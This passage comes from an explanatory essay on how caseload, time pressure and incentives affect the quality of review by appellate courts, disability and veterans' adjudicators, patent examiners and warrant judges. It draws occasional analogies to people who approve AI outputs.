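Bert Huang, a law professor at Columbia, asked whether the flooded courts began to overturn fewer decisions. He studied civil appeals from the federal trial courts, such as employment, contract and copyright disputes, rather than immigration cases, because the Board's new procedure had changed what kind of immigration ruling reached the courts. The civil appeals were connected to the surge only because the same judges and staff had to handle both kinds of case.

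Huang left out criminal appeals and prisoners' lawsuits. A single new statute or Supreme Court ruling can change outcomes across either group, and several had done so around that time. Civil appeals cover so many areas of law that one such change affects their overall outcomes much less.

The comparison group was the nine other regional circuits, excluding the D.C. Circuit. Huang used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison courts from the change in the flooded ones. If the reversal rate fell by 5 points in the flooded courts and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect of the flood would be a 4-point drop. This method assumes that rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the surge.

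The courts' handling of civil appeals is unlikely to have caused the surge, because the Attorney General ordered the streamlining and the judges did not expect it. Immigration cases also skip the trial courts, so the surge could not have lowered the quality of those courts' civil rulings by crowding their dockets.

From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit changed the ruling in about 10 percent of its civil appeals and the Ninth Circuit in about 13 percent. Huang counted partial reversals and remands as changes, and divided by all appeals that ended, including those never decided on the merits. The table shows his estimates of how far the surge had lowered these rates after three years. The ranges reflect the different lengths of time he allowed for the surge to take effect.

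| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit, percentage points | Ninth Circuit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −3.9 to −4.2 |
| Every party had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 | −4.5 to −4.7 |
| Every party had a lawyer and the US government was not a party | −6.0 to −6.7 | −3.6 to −4.0 |

The second row is a check on whether the fall came only from a change in how the courts treated people without lawyers, whose appeals mostly go to staff attorneys. The third is a check on whether it came from government lawyers being too busy with immigration to spend as much time on civil cases. The fall appears in both rows.

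If the Second Circuit never overturned a correct ruling, *f* is zero in the overturn-rate formula and the overturn rate is *e·d*. If the rulings in civil cases were also wrong as often as before, the error share *e* did not change. A fall from 10 to 6 percent then means the catch rate *d* fell by 40 percent, whatever the error share was. Judges who used to catch half of the wrong rulings would now catch 30 percent. If *f* was above zero, some of the missing reversals would have been mistakes, and the loss would be smaller.

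Huang could check his result against an earlier crisis. In the late 1990s, judges of the Second Circuit retired or died while the Senate delayed their replacements, and by early 1998 five of the court's 13 seats were empty. The chief judge declared a judicial emergency. Four new judges arrived between June and October. The number of civil reversals fell as the vacancies built up, then rebounded once the new judges started work. In the neighbouring Third Circuit, which had no such crisis, reversals stayed roughly level.

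Politics does not explain this pattern well. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees and President Clinton appointed all the new ones, so the court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they recovered. The formal standards of review do not explain it any better, since they would have had to change sharply and then change back within about two years.

An earlier draft, Huang's *Measuring Judicial Discretion* (2007), also looked at appeals that ended before reaching a panel of judges. It estimated that the surge raised the share of civil appeals dismissed at that stage by 6 to 7 percentage points. By these estimates, people who appealed did worse at both stages.

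### How overload could lower the reversal rate

Huang's data do not identify individual judges or show how they worked, so he could not establish the mechanism. Several are possible, and none requires a judge to decide consciously to defer. Ruggero Aldisert of the Third Circuit warned that judges affirm some cases because a reversal would take a long, researched opinion. Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit said that too many appeals fail because a lawyer did not raise a point at the right time or in the right way. Relying on such lapses saves time and usually helps the side that won below, because the appellant is the one who had to object. Overloaded courts may also hear fewer oral arguments or leave more of the work to staff.

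Huang also offers a more favourable interpretation. Appellate judges have an advantage over trial judges partly because they have more time to study a question. With less time, they lose some of that advantage, and if they kept overturning as many rulings as before, they might introduce errors instead of correcting them. Deferring more could then be the best response to overload, though appellants would still be worse off than when the judges had enough time.

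### Lavie, Newman and the disputed 1.3 points

Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge and reached a different conclusion about the Ninth Circuit. He found that its judges coped by dissenting less, while the Second Circuit reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide. He estimated that the Second Circuit's reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a third of Huang's estimate. Lavie blamed the court's rigid procedures, especially its practice of offering oral argument in most cases. He argued that if a court won't cut back on procedure, the quality of its decisions will suffer instead.

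Lawyers at the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog are sceptical of both studies. They note that Huang and Lavie used the same data but different statistical methods to predict what would have happened without the surge. They also report that the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate jumped from under 3 percent to over 11 percent in 2005, a larger change than either study estimated. But the blog probably counted only outright reversals, since Huang's rate for the same court was already about 10 percent before the surge. A change in how the court labelled reversals and remands could therefore have caused the jump, a problem Huang avoided by combining the two.

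Jon Newman, a senior judge on the Second Circuit and its former chief judge, replied to Lavie in print. He accepted the 1.3-point figure but denied that it showed worse decisions. He argued that a court's mix of cases varies from year to year, and that a change this small most likely means slightly fewer appeals deserved to succeed. Lavie had not identified any affirmance that should have been a reversal.

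Newman also disputed the claim that reversals take longer to write. A judge who reverses may need to address only one of the appellant's arguments, while a judge who affirms must answer all the major ones. He cited reversals of his own that ran to three or four pages and affirmances of 29 and 35.

His figures on workload matter for Huang's study too. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66 percent between 2001 and 2005, but a hand count of court calendars showed that panels considered only 16 percent more cases, up from 1,325 to 1,531. Most of the new cases were waiting in a queue, with pending agency appeals growing from 312 at the start of 2002 to 4,924 at the end of 2004. If overload did cause a 4-point fall in reversals, either a modest increase in the judges' own work had a large effect, or much of the strain fell on the staff who prepare cases for them.

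Newman is right that a change in the mix of cases could easily produce a fall of 1.3 points. It explains Huang's results less convincingly, because a fall of about 4 points appeared in both flooded courts and a similar dip had accompanied the earlier vacancies. Newman was also defending his own court, and he had once seen workload differently. In a 1993 passage that Huang's draft quotes, he wrote: "My standards are changing. Heavy volume is taking its toll."

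### Howell's replication

In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) repeated part of Huang's analysis. Using the courts' own administrative data, he found the same two dips in the Second Circuit's civil reversals, one during the vacancies and one during the surge. But the number of reversals stayed flat in CourtListener, a public database that has nearly all published federal opinions but far fewer unpublished ones.

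Howell concludes that CourtListener's data are too poor to show the effect. Judges may instead have kept reviewing the important, published cases as carefully as before and cut back on the routine ones. The first half of Howell's exercise confirms that Huang's pattern is in the official data, but it isn't an independent test because it uses the same records of the same event. Howell also warns that the usual statistical tests may be unreliable in his own study, since only four of its 24 courts had large expansions. Huang's margins of error may also be too narrow, since only two of his 11 circuits received the surge of cases.

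In his main study, Howell instead tested whether courts overturn more decisions after they gain judges. He collected more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the margin of error ran from −0.31 to +1.31. (The paper's results table gives a smaller estimate, 0.3 points.) When Howell varied how many new judges counted as an expansion, the estimates ranged from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 7. His software also classified the outcome differently than he did in about 14 of 100 sampled opinions. The study is too imprecise to support or contradict Huang's finding.

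### A lighter caseload in Israel

Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied what happened when judges got less work. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars, who can decide small civil cases, to two of its six magistrate's court districts to try out evening hearings. Officials chose those districts because their courthouses were conveniently located in cities and already had guards in the evening, so the choice had nothing to do with how the judges were performing. Each judge's civil caseload there fell by about 14 percent.

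The researchers took a random sample of 2,085 small claims from 2011 and 2014. They excluded cases that the new registrars had decided, so the figures are for judges whose caseload had become lighter.

| Small claims, 2011 → 2014 | Two districts with new registrars | Four other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the case on its merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
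| Average length of judgment, in pages | 1.42 → 2.48 | 1.62 → 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won everything claimed | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

With lighter caseloads, judges held fuller proceedings and plaintiffs won more. A follow-up study of the same reform, *Judging Fast or Slow*, found particularly large benefits for female and Arab plaintiffs. One explanation it considers is that judges rely less on implicit bias when they have more time.

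A caseload only 14 percent lighter seems unlikely to have doubled the share of cases decided on the merits by itself, so something else may have changed in the two districts. Some of the smaller effects, such as the one on witnesses, disappeared in stricter statistical tests. The judges were hearing these claims for the first time, so the study is evidence about effort under pressure in general and only indirectly about review. It also cannot establish that the additional wins were correct. Engel and Weinshall had hoped to use appeals to measure accuracy, but only two cases in their sample were appealed.

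### Less time per patent

There is better evidence on whether patent examiners make correct decisions. They check whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The law favours the applicant, because an examiner who cannot state a valid reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions and any correspondence with the applicant.

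With each promotion, the US Patent Office cuts the hours an examiner is allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, and it enforces the limits through production quotas. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better ones.

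The time examiners are allowed falls by about half between the lowest and highest ranks studied. Over that range, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after controlling for experience. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because they require piecing together several earlier documents.

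To see whether the additional patents deserved approval, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventions were patented in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules and spend more on each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's review time, the inventions that examiner approved were less likely to be patented there too, so the extra approvals seem to include more mistakes. However, examiners who reach the top rank also no longer need a supervisor to approve their decisions, which could explain part of the change at that step.

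This is the best evidence in this group that time pressure lowers the catch rate. The researchers observed the same reviewers with more and less time, and had an outside check on their decisions. The task also resembles approving AI outputs, because reviewers have to justify rejecting an application but not accepting one.

### The parole study

A better-known study of tired judges is weaker evidence. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges ruled for prisoners less often as a session went on, and more often again after a meal break. But the order of cases within a session was not random. If prisoners without lawyers tend to come last before a break, the success rate will drop then even when the judges are alert. Howell adds that nobody has replicated the finding. Planting mistakes at known positions in a session would be a better test of whether reviewers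 catch fewer errors late in it.

### Short decisions as a way of coping

The Second Circuit eventually dealt with its backlog by changing its procedure. From 30 September 2005, it put asylum cases on a "non-argument calendar", which sent each of several panels 12 cases a week, and later nine. A case received an oral hearing only if one of the panel's three judges asked for it. The backlog of agency appeals fell from 4,924 at the end of 2004 to 1,594 five years later. The Ninth Circuit's backlog rose from 6,509 to 7,084 over the same period.

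Judges moved fewer cases to the regular calendar for hearings over time, from 109 in 2006 to 13 in 2016. Newman attributes the decline to the court having settled most of the legal questions by then, which left routine disputes about whether an immigration judge should have believed a witness. The decline could also have occurred because judges had grown used to approving these cases. An organisation that lets AI reviewers escalate doubtful outputs would have the same difficulty interpreting a falling escalation rate.

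Courts of appeals had been saving time in similar ways for decades. An average circuit judge had to review 73 appeals a year in 1950 and 329 by the time Levy (2014) was writing. The courts responded mainly by issuing unpublished decisions, which can be very short. McAlister (2020), in *Downright Indifference*, examined the 104 decisions the Fourth Circuit issued in the first week of October 2016. In 48 of the 69 appeals by people without lawyers, the court gave no reasoning of its own and wrote only that it affirmed for the trial judge's reasons or had found no error. It did this in just three of the 35 appeals where the appellant had a lawyer.

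The losing party cannot tell from a one-line affirmance whether anyone studied the case. McAlister also found that the use of unpublished decisions over the previous 20 years did not track the number of cases. Courts adopted the practice to handle a surge in cases and kept expanding it after the surge had eased.

### The Board's rules in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has recently tried to speed up the Board again. In April 2025 it reduced the Board from 28 members to 15. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026), a rule the department issued in February 2026 would require the Board to dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within 15 days to consider it. The rule would also give most people 10 days to appeal instead of 30.

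Under the 2002 procedure, a member still had to decide whether the immigration judge's ruling should stand. NepYork's *Immigrants Facing Deportation Will Now Struggle to Appeal* explains that under the new rule, one member could end an appeal by not referring it to the others. The immigration judge's decision would then become final. The Board could correct mistakes only in cases its members had picked out in those first days. If they picked out 20 percent of the wrong decisions, the catch rate could not exceed 20 percent, however carefully they reviewed those cases.

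In its public comment, the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026) objected that members would have to choose without a complete record, and warned that the rule would shift errors and caseloads to the federal courts. Huang's results suggest that if this led to another surge, it could also affect people with unrelated civil appeals.

On 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal court blocked the default dismissals and the 10-day deadline, according to AILA's *Federal Court Blocks Key Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026). Other parts of the rule took effect and were still in force in June, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026).

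## Disability and veterans' benefits: review in very large numbers

The Supreme Court once called the Social Security Administration (SSA) "probably the largest adjudication agency in the western world". *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) reports that SSA administrative law judges decided 629,337 disability claims in 2013. A refused claim can go through several successive kinds of review, so the agency's records allow a rough comparison between them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which does similar work for former soldiers, offers a rarer kind of evidence because it checked a random sample of its own decisions for more than a decade.

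### A disability claim from first decision to federal court

A person whose health keeps them from working applies to SSA for disability benefits. An examiner in a state agency decides the claim from the medical records, usually without meeting the applicant. Someone who gets a refusal can then go through four more stages:

1. **Reconsideration.** A different examiner goes through the file and decides again, still on paper.
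2. **Hearing.** An administrative law judge questions the claimant, accepts new evidence and decides the claim afresh.
3. **Appeals Council.** A body inside SSA reviews the judge's decision on paper.
4. **Federal district court.** A judge outside the agency reviews the decision, with deference on the facts, and usually sends a faulty one back instead of awarding benefits.

| Stage | How often it changes the result | Period |
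|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | About 15% approved | Early 2020s |
| Hearing | 57.6% approved | Year to July 2026 |
| Appeals Council | 1% reversed, 14% sent back | Mid-2010s |
| Federal district court | About 45% sent back | 2015 |

The hearing rate comes from Chronicle Legal, a website that compiles SSA's data. Judges approved 204,649 of the 355,317 claims they decided. The court rate compares the 8,646 cases that courts sent back in fiscal 2015 with the 19,222 disability cases they closed in the year to June 2015. Both counts come from Gelbach and Marcus.

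In 2015 the average waits at the four stages inside SSA were 114, 113, 480 and 386 days, so a claimant needed almost three years to reach a court. Some people with good claims give up before then. Others get sicker and file a new claim, which SSA allows only if they abandon the appeal.

### Why a hearing changes more than a second reading

Suppose 1,000 people ask for reconsideration and the examiners approve 150. If the other 850 all had a hearing, judges would approve about 490 of them at the current rate. If the judges were right, reconsideration would have caught 150 of 640 wrong refusals, a catch rate of 23 percent.

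Counting every reversal as an error is unfair to the examiners. Claimants who persist probably have stronger claims than those who stop. The judge also sees a different file. By the time of the hearing, a disease may have progressed and doctors may have run new tests, so a judge who approves the claim may be recognising a disability that nobody had documented when the examiner refused it.

Veterans' claims give some idea of how often new evidence can change a decision without a hearing. A veteran whose claim is refused can bring new evidence to the same department by filing a supplemental claim. According to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, the number of these claims grew from 50,102 in fiscal 2019 to 685,669 in fiscal 2025, and roughly half led to at least partial relief. Veterans file them when they have new evidence, so the rate is a poor guide to what would happen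 if everyone did.

The judge's freedom to decide afresh can't explain the gap by itself, because the second examiner can do so too. But that examiner has similar training and applies the same rules to much the same records, so will tend to repeat the first examiner's mistakes.

At a hearing, the judge can also ask about things that medical records often leave out, such as how long the claimant can sit or what happens on a bad day. These questions probably raise the catch rate, but they may also raise the false-overturn rate. One judge complained to Gelbach and Marcus that claimants can testify "in an obviously coached manner".

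Many claimants have a lawyer or other representative by this stage. A good one finds missing records and asks the treating doctor legally relevant questions. Lawyers who earn a fee only when the claimant wins also have reason to turn down weak claims, so a higher success rate among their clients would partly reflect which claims they accepted.

These rates cannot separate the four influences, but the Social Security Administration did test removing the second reading, reconsideration, in ten states. The test applied to applications filed from October 1999 and lasted until March 2020.

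Someone who rechecks an AI's output against the same file the AI used is in much the same position as the second examiner. If the disability system is a guide, letting the affected person add facts would help more than adding another reader.

### Production targets and the spread between judges

SSA has asked its judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. Gelbach and Marcus report that a judge spends about two and a half hours on each case, which typically involves hundreds of pages of medical records. In an earlier study for the Administrative Conference, they interviewed 24 judges, most of whom first opened a file between a day and a week before the hearing. One called this the "just in time" approach, according to excerpts in the blog post *Interesting Study On Federal Court Litigation* (2016). A tracking program called "How MI Doing" shows judges how many cases they have decided and how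 many were sent back. The judges' association sued over the caseload target, complaining that slipshod work "demeaned" its members in the eyes of the federal judiciary.

Some appellate judges say that overload makes them more likely to affirm. It may make a disability judge more likely to overturn. A refusal takes a staff writer about eight hours to draft, and only a refusal can reach court, because SSA generally cannot appeal when its own judge awards benefits. If time pressure favours the outcome that needs less defending, an overloaded disability judge will overturn too many denials.

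David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, is the extreme case. He approved 1,280 of the 1,284 claims he decided in fiscal 2010, his sixth year in a row with more than 1,000 decisions. SSA did not treat his record as a warning and transferred 1,186 old cases to his office between 2006 and 2011, when it rated judges only on how many cases they decided. The practice became public when a whistleblower went to the *Wall Street Journal*. Daugherty later admitted taking kickbacks from a lawyer whose clients he approved.

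Few judges take bribes, so Daugherty's case is weak evidence about other judges. But his record shows that review in name only can have a very high overturn rate. Unless nearly every refusal that reached him was wrong, he overturned correct and incorrect ones alike. A reviewer who overturns every decision adds no more information than one who upholds every decision, because in both cases the catch rate equals the false-overturn rate.

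SSA tightened its supervision of judges after the scandal. Judges had approved more than 70 percent of the claims they decided on the merits in 2010, and by 2013 the approval rate was 48 percent. The two figures may treat dismissed cases differently, so the real fall may be smaller. Even so, judges seem to have raised their threshold for approving claims once approvals attracted scrutiny.

Judges also differ from one another in how often they approve claims, as TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reported in *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts*. A wide spread in approval rates is good evidence that these judges do not just ratify the examiners' refusals, since judges who did so would all have rates near zero. It is poor evidence of accuracy because, as with the appeals panels, it shows that some decisions must be wrong but not which judges made them.

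### What the Appeals Council misses

At the Appeals Council, an analyst spends about four hours on a case. An adjudicator then decides five to twelve cases a day, which leaves 40 to 96 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

Cases that the Council looks at twice suggest that its low overturn rate does not mean the judges' decisions are mostly sound. When a claimant sues, an SSA lawyer has to defend the decision in court. In about 15 percent of these cases, the lawyer and the Council agree that the decision, which the Council had let stand, does not comply with SSA's own view of the law, and the agency asks the court to send it back.

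The second look takes place after the claimant has filed a lawsuit, when a lawyer must either find an argument for the decision or admit that there isn't one. These cases show that the Council missed some errors that the agency could recognize by its own standards. They are not a random sample of what the Council reviews, so 15 percent is not its general error rate.

### Federal courts, from Brooklyn to Little Rock

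Federal courts send back almost half of the disability cases they decide, but only about 2 percent of all the denials that administrative law judges issue. An administrative law judge with about 540 cases a year can expect about six to be sent back. A judge who cares mainly about the production target has little reason to change anything because of those six.

A remand does not mean that the claimant should have won. Gelbach and Marcus cite a 2007 government finding that 66 percent of claimants whose cases the courts remanded eventually received benefits. In their cost estimate, they assume that judges made a quarter of those awards to get rid of troublesome cases. If that guess is right, about half of all remands led to a correct award.

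District judges may also misjudge what an ordinary claim looks like. They never see the claims that SSA approved, so a claim that is weak by the agency's standards can look strong beside the others they review. Administrative law judges see letters from the same doctors repeatedly. "We know which doctors are trustworthy and which ones aren't," one said, adding that they could not write this in a decision. Gelbach and Marcus still think the courts identify faulty decisions fairly well, because federal judges have more time and staff. SSA's chief judge conceded in 2007 that most of the decisions the courts sent back had failed to follow agency policy.

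The remand rate depends heavily on where the claimant lives. Before 2016, judges in Brooklyn sent back about 70 percent of disability cases, while those in Little Rock, Arkansas, sent back 20 percent. Judges in the same district tended to remand at similar rates. Gelbach and Marcus found that the judges' ideology, how urban the district was and administrative law judges' caseloads explained little of the difference between districts. Which regional court of appeals oversaw the district explained part of it, presumably because that court sets the law that district judges apply.

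They suspect that the hearing offices account for much of the rest. An office in a low-remand district had stable management, and its judges circulated summaries of the local court's decisions. Staff at an office in a high-remand district described volatile management and poorly written decisions. If they are right, the difference between districts belongs in the error share *e* of the overturn-rate formula, whereas the differences between randomly assigned appeals panels had to come from the reviewers. The evidence is thin, though. Interviews at two offices cannot rule out local habits among federal judges, which would also make neighbours decide alike. Bad relations with a demanding court might also have lowered morale in the second office.

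Their conclusions about workload are in some tension. They found little statistical connection between caseloads and outcomes, yet they argue that only a dramatic cut in caseloads would sharply lower the remand rate. Both could be true, because if nearly every judge works under the same target, comparing somewhat busier judges with somewhat less busy ones cannot show what halving the load would do.

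Their cost estimate raises the question of whether the money would do more good earlier in the process. In 2015, SSA paid $38.1 million towards the legal costs of claimants who won in court, enough to employ about 240 more administrative law judges, an increase of 18 percent. The courts corrected at most six or seven errors per judge. Hiring would be the better use of the money if lighter caseloads prevented seven errors per judge, but nobody has measured whether they would.

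Gelbach and Marcus also defend the courts because outsiders who see many cases can spot patterns. They propose a table with a row for each administrative law judge and a column for each common flaw. Each cell gives the share of complaints about that flaw that the court upheld. High numbers across one row suggest a problem with that judge, and high numbers in every row for one office suggest bad management there. High numbers down a whole column suggest a bad policy. Gelbach and Marcus knew of no court that kept such a table, but a company could easily build one from the overrides of its AI system, with a row for each version of the model.

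In the early 1980s, SSA cut off benefits for hundreds of thousands of people, and the courts received a surge of appeals. The share of cases the courts sent back rose from 19 percent in 1980 to nearly 60 percent in 1984. In the immigration surge of 2002, by contrast, the extra work seems to have lowered reversals in unrelated cases. The SSA surge was made up of the faulty decisions themselves, and the rise in *e* was large enough to outweigh any loss of care.

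### The veterans' board and its accuracy rate

A veteran who disagrees with a decision by the Department of Veterans Affairs can appeal to the department's own Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to the independent veterans' court. The Board issued 103,245 decisions in fiscal 2023, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency.

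Each month, staff lawyers at the Board check a random sample of draft decisions against checklists. They look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", because they must respect the judges' discretion. If most of the lawyers and their chief agree that a draft contains such an error, they send the judge a memo. Judges can correct the draft or leave it alone, and the Board does not track which they choose. The accuracy rate is the share of sampled drafts in which the lawyers found no error.

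In fiscal 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the appeals system that Congress created in 2017, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent, just below the target of 92. From 2019 to 2022, the veterans' court sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it.

The two figures are arithmetically compatible. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 decisions contain an error and veterans appeal 100 of the 1,000. If those 100 include all 80 faulty ones, the court will send back 80 percent of its cases even though 92 percent of the Board's decisions are sound. For this to happen, veterans and their lawyers would have to find every faulty decision and appeal only 20 of the 920 sound ones.

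A likelier explanation is that the court and the staff lawyers count different things as errors. The most common error the lawyers found, at 31 percent of the total, was a Board judge wrongly sending a case back to the department's benefits office. About three quarters of the court's reasons for remand were that the Board had not adequately explained its decision. A judge can easily write an inadequate explanation without making an undebatable mistake.

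Board officials reply that the law does not define an adequate explanation, which leaves the court free to send back almost anything. They add that the court rarely reverses a decision outright and that many remands come from mediation, without a judge examining the case. The objection has some merit, because a better explanation may lead to the same refusal. But officials at the court told GAO that when the department agrees to a remand, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The department's lawyers would also have little reason to keep conceding sound decisions.

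The accuracy figure was also poorly supported. One official calculated it, nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

### A random test of quality review

An earlier version of this programme allowed a much stronger test. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff lawyers, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. The judge could then correct the opinion before the veteran received it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that failed on appeal.

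Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed opinions should have been equally good on average before the review. If the review removed errors that mattered to the court, the court should have sent back fewer of the reviewed opinions. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the Board's decisions failed on appeal.

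The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result. Suppose the court would send back 80 of every 100 appealed decisions without the review, and the review had corrected 6 percent of those 80. The court would then have sent back about 75, and a five-point difference should be visible in data of this size.

If the chance of a check made judges more careful with every opinion, reviewed and unreviewed opinions would have improved together, and the comparison would have missed that benefit. But the programme was also meant to correct the drafts it selected, and it failed to do so.

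Ho and colleagues had access to the Board's internal records, and one of them, David Ames, had run the quality review office, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. They concluded that the failure was probably built into the programme, because every error the staff lawyers reported lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to keep high.

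### How an accuracy rate can measure leniency

The formula for the overturn rate shows the conflict. The Board's accuracy rate is 100 percent minus the percentage of drafts in which its own reviewers report an error. Suppose 40 percent of drafts have a flaw the court would object to, and the reviewers never flag a sound draft.

| Share of flawed drafts the reviewers flag | Drafts flagged | Reported accuracy |
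|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 94% |
| 30% | 12% | 88% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

The drafts are equally bad in all three rows, but reported accuracy is highest where the reviewers catch the fewest errors. An office with a target of 92 percent can therefore meet it by improving its decisions or by narrowing what it counts as an error. Narrowing the definition is much easier and doesn't require anyone to act dishonestly. A rule that reviewers must respect a judge's discretion sounds reasonable, and it narrows the definition in the same way.

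The Board was still advertising 94 percent accuracy when the study came out, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). Ames called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" and said that talented lawyers had spent time producing it when they could have been reducing errors. A company that reports how often its staff accept an AI's outputs is publishing the same kind of figure, which would also look better if the staff stopped checking.

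Part of the problem is that the same programme was meant both to find and fix errors and to reassure Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, describes deep ambiguity at three federal agencies about the purpose of quality assurance. Reviewers should report as many real errors as possible if the goal is to fix them, but the goal of reassuring Congress creates an incentive to report few, unless someone outside the programme checks what the reviewers missed. The veterans' court provides that check, but only for decisions that veterans appeal.

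GAO recommended that the Board write down how it calculates accuracy, study why the court sends decisions back, and examine whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board generally agreed, except with the recommendation on consistency. According to GAO, the Board has since begun work on a monthly report that will show each judge which of their decisions the court returned.

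## Search warrants and default judgments: review with no opposing side

Veterans and disability claimants can appeal a decision they think is wrong, but someone whose home the police want to search usually can't object beforehand, because the police ask a judge for a warrant without telling them. The judge sees only the officer's affidavit, a sworn statement. Default judgments also involve only one side. When a company sues someone who never responds, the court checks the company's papers and rules on those alone.

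People who approve AI outputs are often in the same position as a judge reviewing a warrant application or a request for default judgment. They receive a finished request with a supporting file, and nobody argues against it. They also see every request, so the selection effects that complicate appeal statistics are weaker.

### Review without an opponent

An opposing lawyer searches the file for mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the ones the lawyer points out. The lawyer can also add facts the applicant left out. Without an opponent, the judge has to search the whole file, and even a careful reader may not notice what is missing from it.

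Judges also get little feedback on their approvals. An officer whose request fails can revise it and try again, so the judge hears about refusals. But judges probably don't learn whether the searches they approved found anything, according to de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley's *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025). Defendants can later ask a court to exclude the evidence, but they succeeded in excluding physical evidence in only 0.69 percent of the 7,500 criminal cases in an older study that the paper cites.

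If the police find nothing, there is normally no prosecution in which to challenge the warrant. Police can also get someone's emails from the provider without that person knowing, as de Figueiredo explains in the Proof Over Precedent podcast episode *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026).

There is good reason, then, to expect judges to catch a smaller share of errors when no one argues the other side. But nobody has measured the effect here, because that would require giving judges the same files with and without an opponent.

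### Utah's electronic warrants

Police officers in Utah apply for warrants online by filling in a template, and the system alerts the judge on call at any hour. The judge looks for probable cause, which is enough evidence for a reasonable person to think that a crime was likely committed and that the search will find evidence of it. The judge then approves the request, or refuses it and gives a reason.

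The system records, to the second, when the judge first opens the affidavit and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for 33,465 applications, which more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They also had the text of most approved affidavits, but could not get the text of refused or withdrawn ones.

Judges approved over 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. These figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. Including them lowers the rates to 90 and 97 percent, as Máximo Langer notes in a review for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. Reviews were also short before the electronic system. In a 1985 study, researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings recorded a median of two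 minutes and 12 seconds.

Judges refused between 6 and 7 percent of applications on first submission. That is close to the 7.9 percent reversal rate in the federal courts of appeals, where three judges receive written arguments from both sides. The overturn rate alone would not distinguish these two kinds of review.

Judges took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve a warrant and 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse one. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges expect to approve. They argue that refusing could be quicker, since a judge can refuse after finding one missing element but must check every element to approve. But a judge who refuses also has to write a reason, and doubtful requests take longer to think about. The gap is therefore weak evidence about what judges expect, though it suggests that refusing is more work, as it was for patent examiners.

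Some judges approved nearly every request, while others in the same district approved less than 80 percent. Police officers told the researchers that they often held a request back until a more favourable judge was on duty. If they held back their weaker requests, the lenient judges approved nearly everything despite getting worse applications, and the real gap in strictness is wider than the gap in approval rates.

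### The reading-time test

A very short review time can prove that a judge did not read the file, because there is a limit to how fast people read, but a long one is little evidence that the judge did, since the recorded time includes interruptions such as phone calls. The same test applies to health insurers' doctors who sign off on refusals in seconds.

An average adult reads about 250 words a minute, or 750 words in three minutes. The median approved affidavit has 979 words and would take nearly four minutes to read. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

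However, judges may not need to read every word. The general template contains 188 words of standard text, and officers add a passage about their own training and experience. The researchers used a language model to pick out the factual part of each affidavit, and the median length of that part was 465 words. Reading that much takes less than two minutes, which leaves about a minute to decide. So whether the median review passes the test depends on how much of the affidavit a judge has to read.

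The fastest reviews are much harder to defend. Judges gave 1,863 approvals in a minute or less, leaving out drunk-driving cases and repeat submissions. The median time was 43 seconds, and the median factual part was 438 words. A judge would have to read about 610 words a minute to finish it, with no time left to think. One judge spent 46 seconds on nearly 2,700 words of argument for entering at night without knocking.

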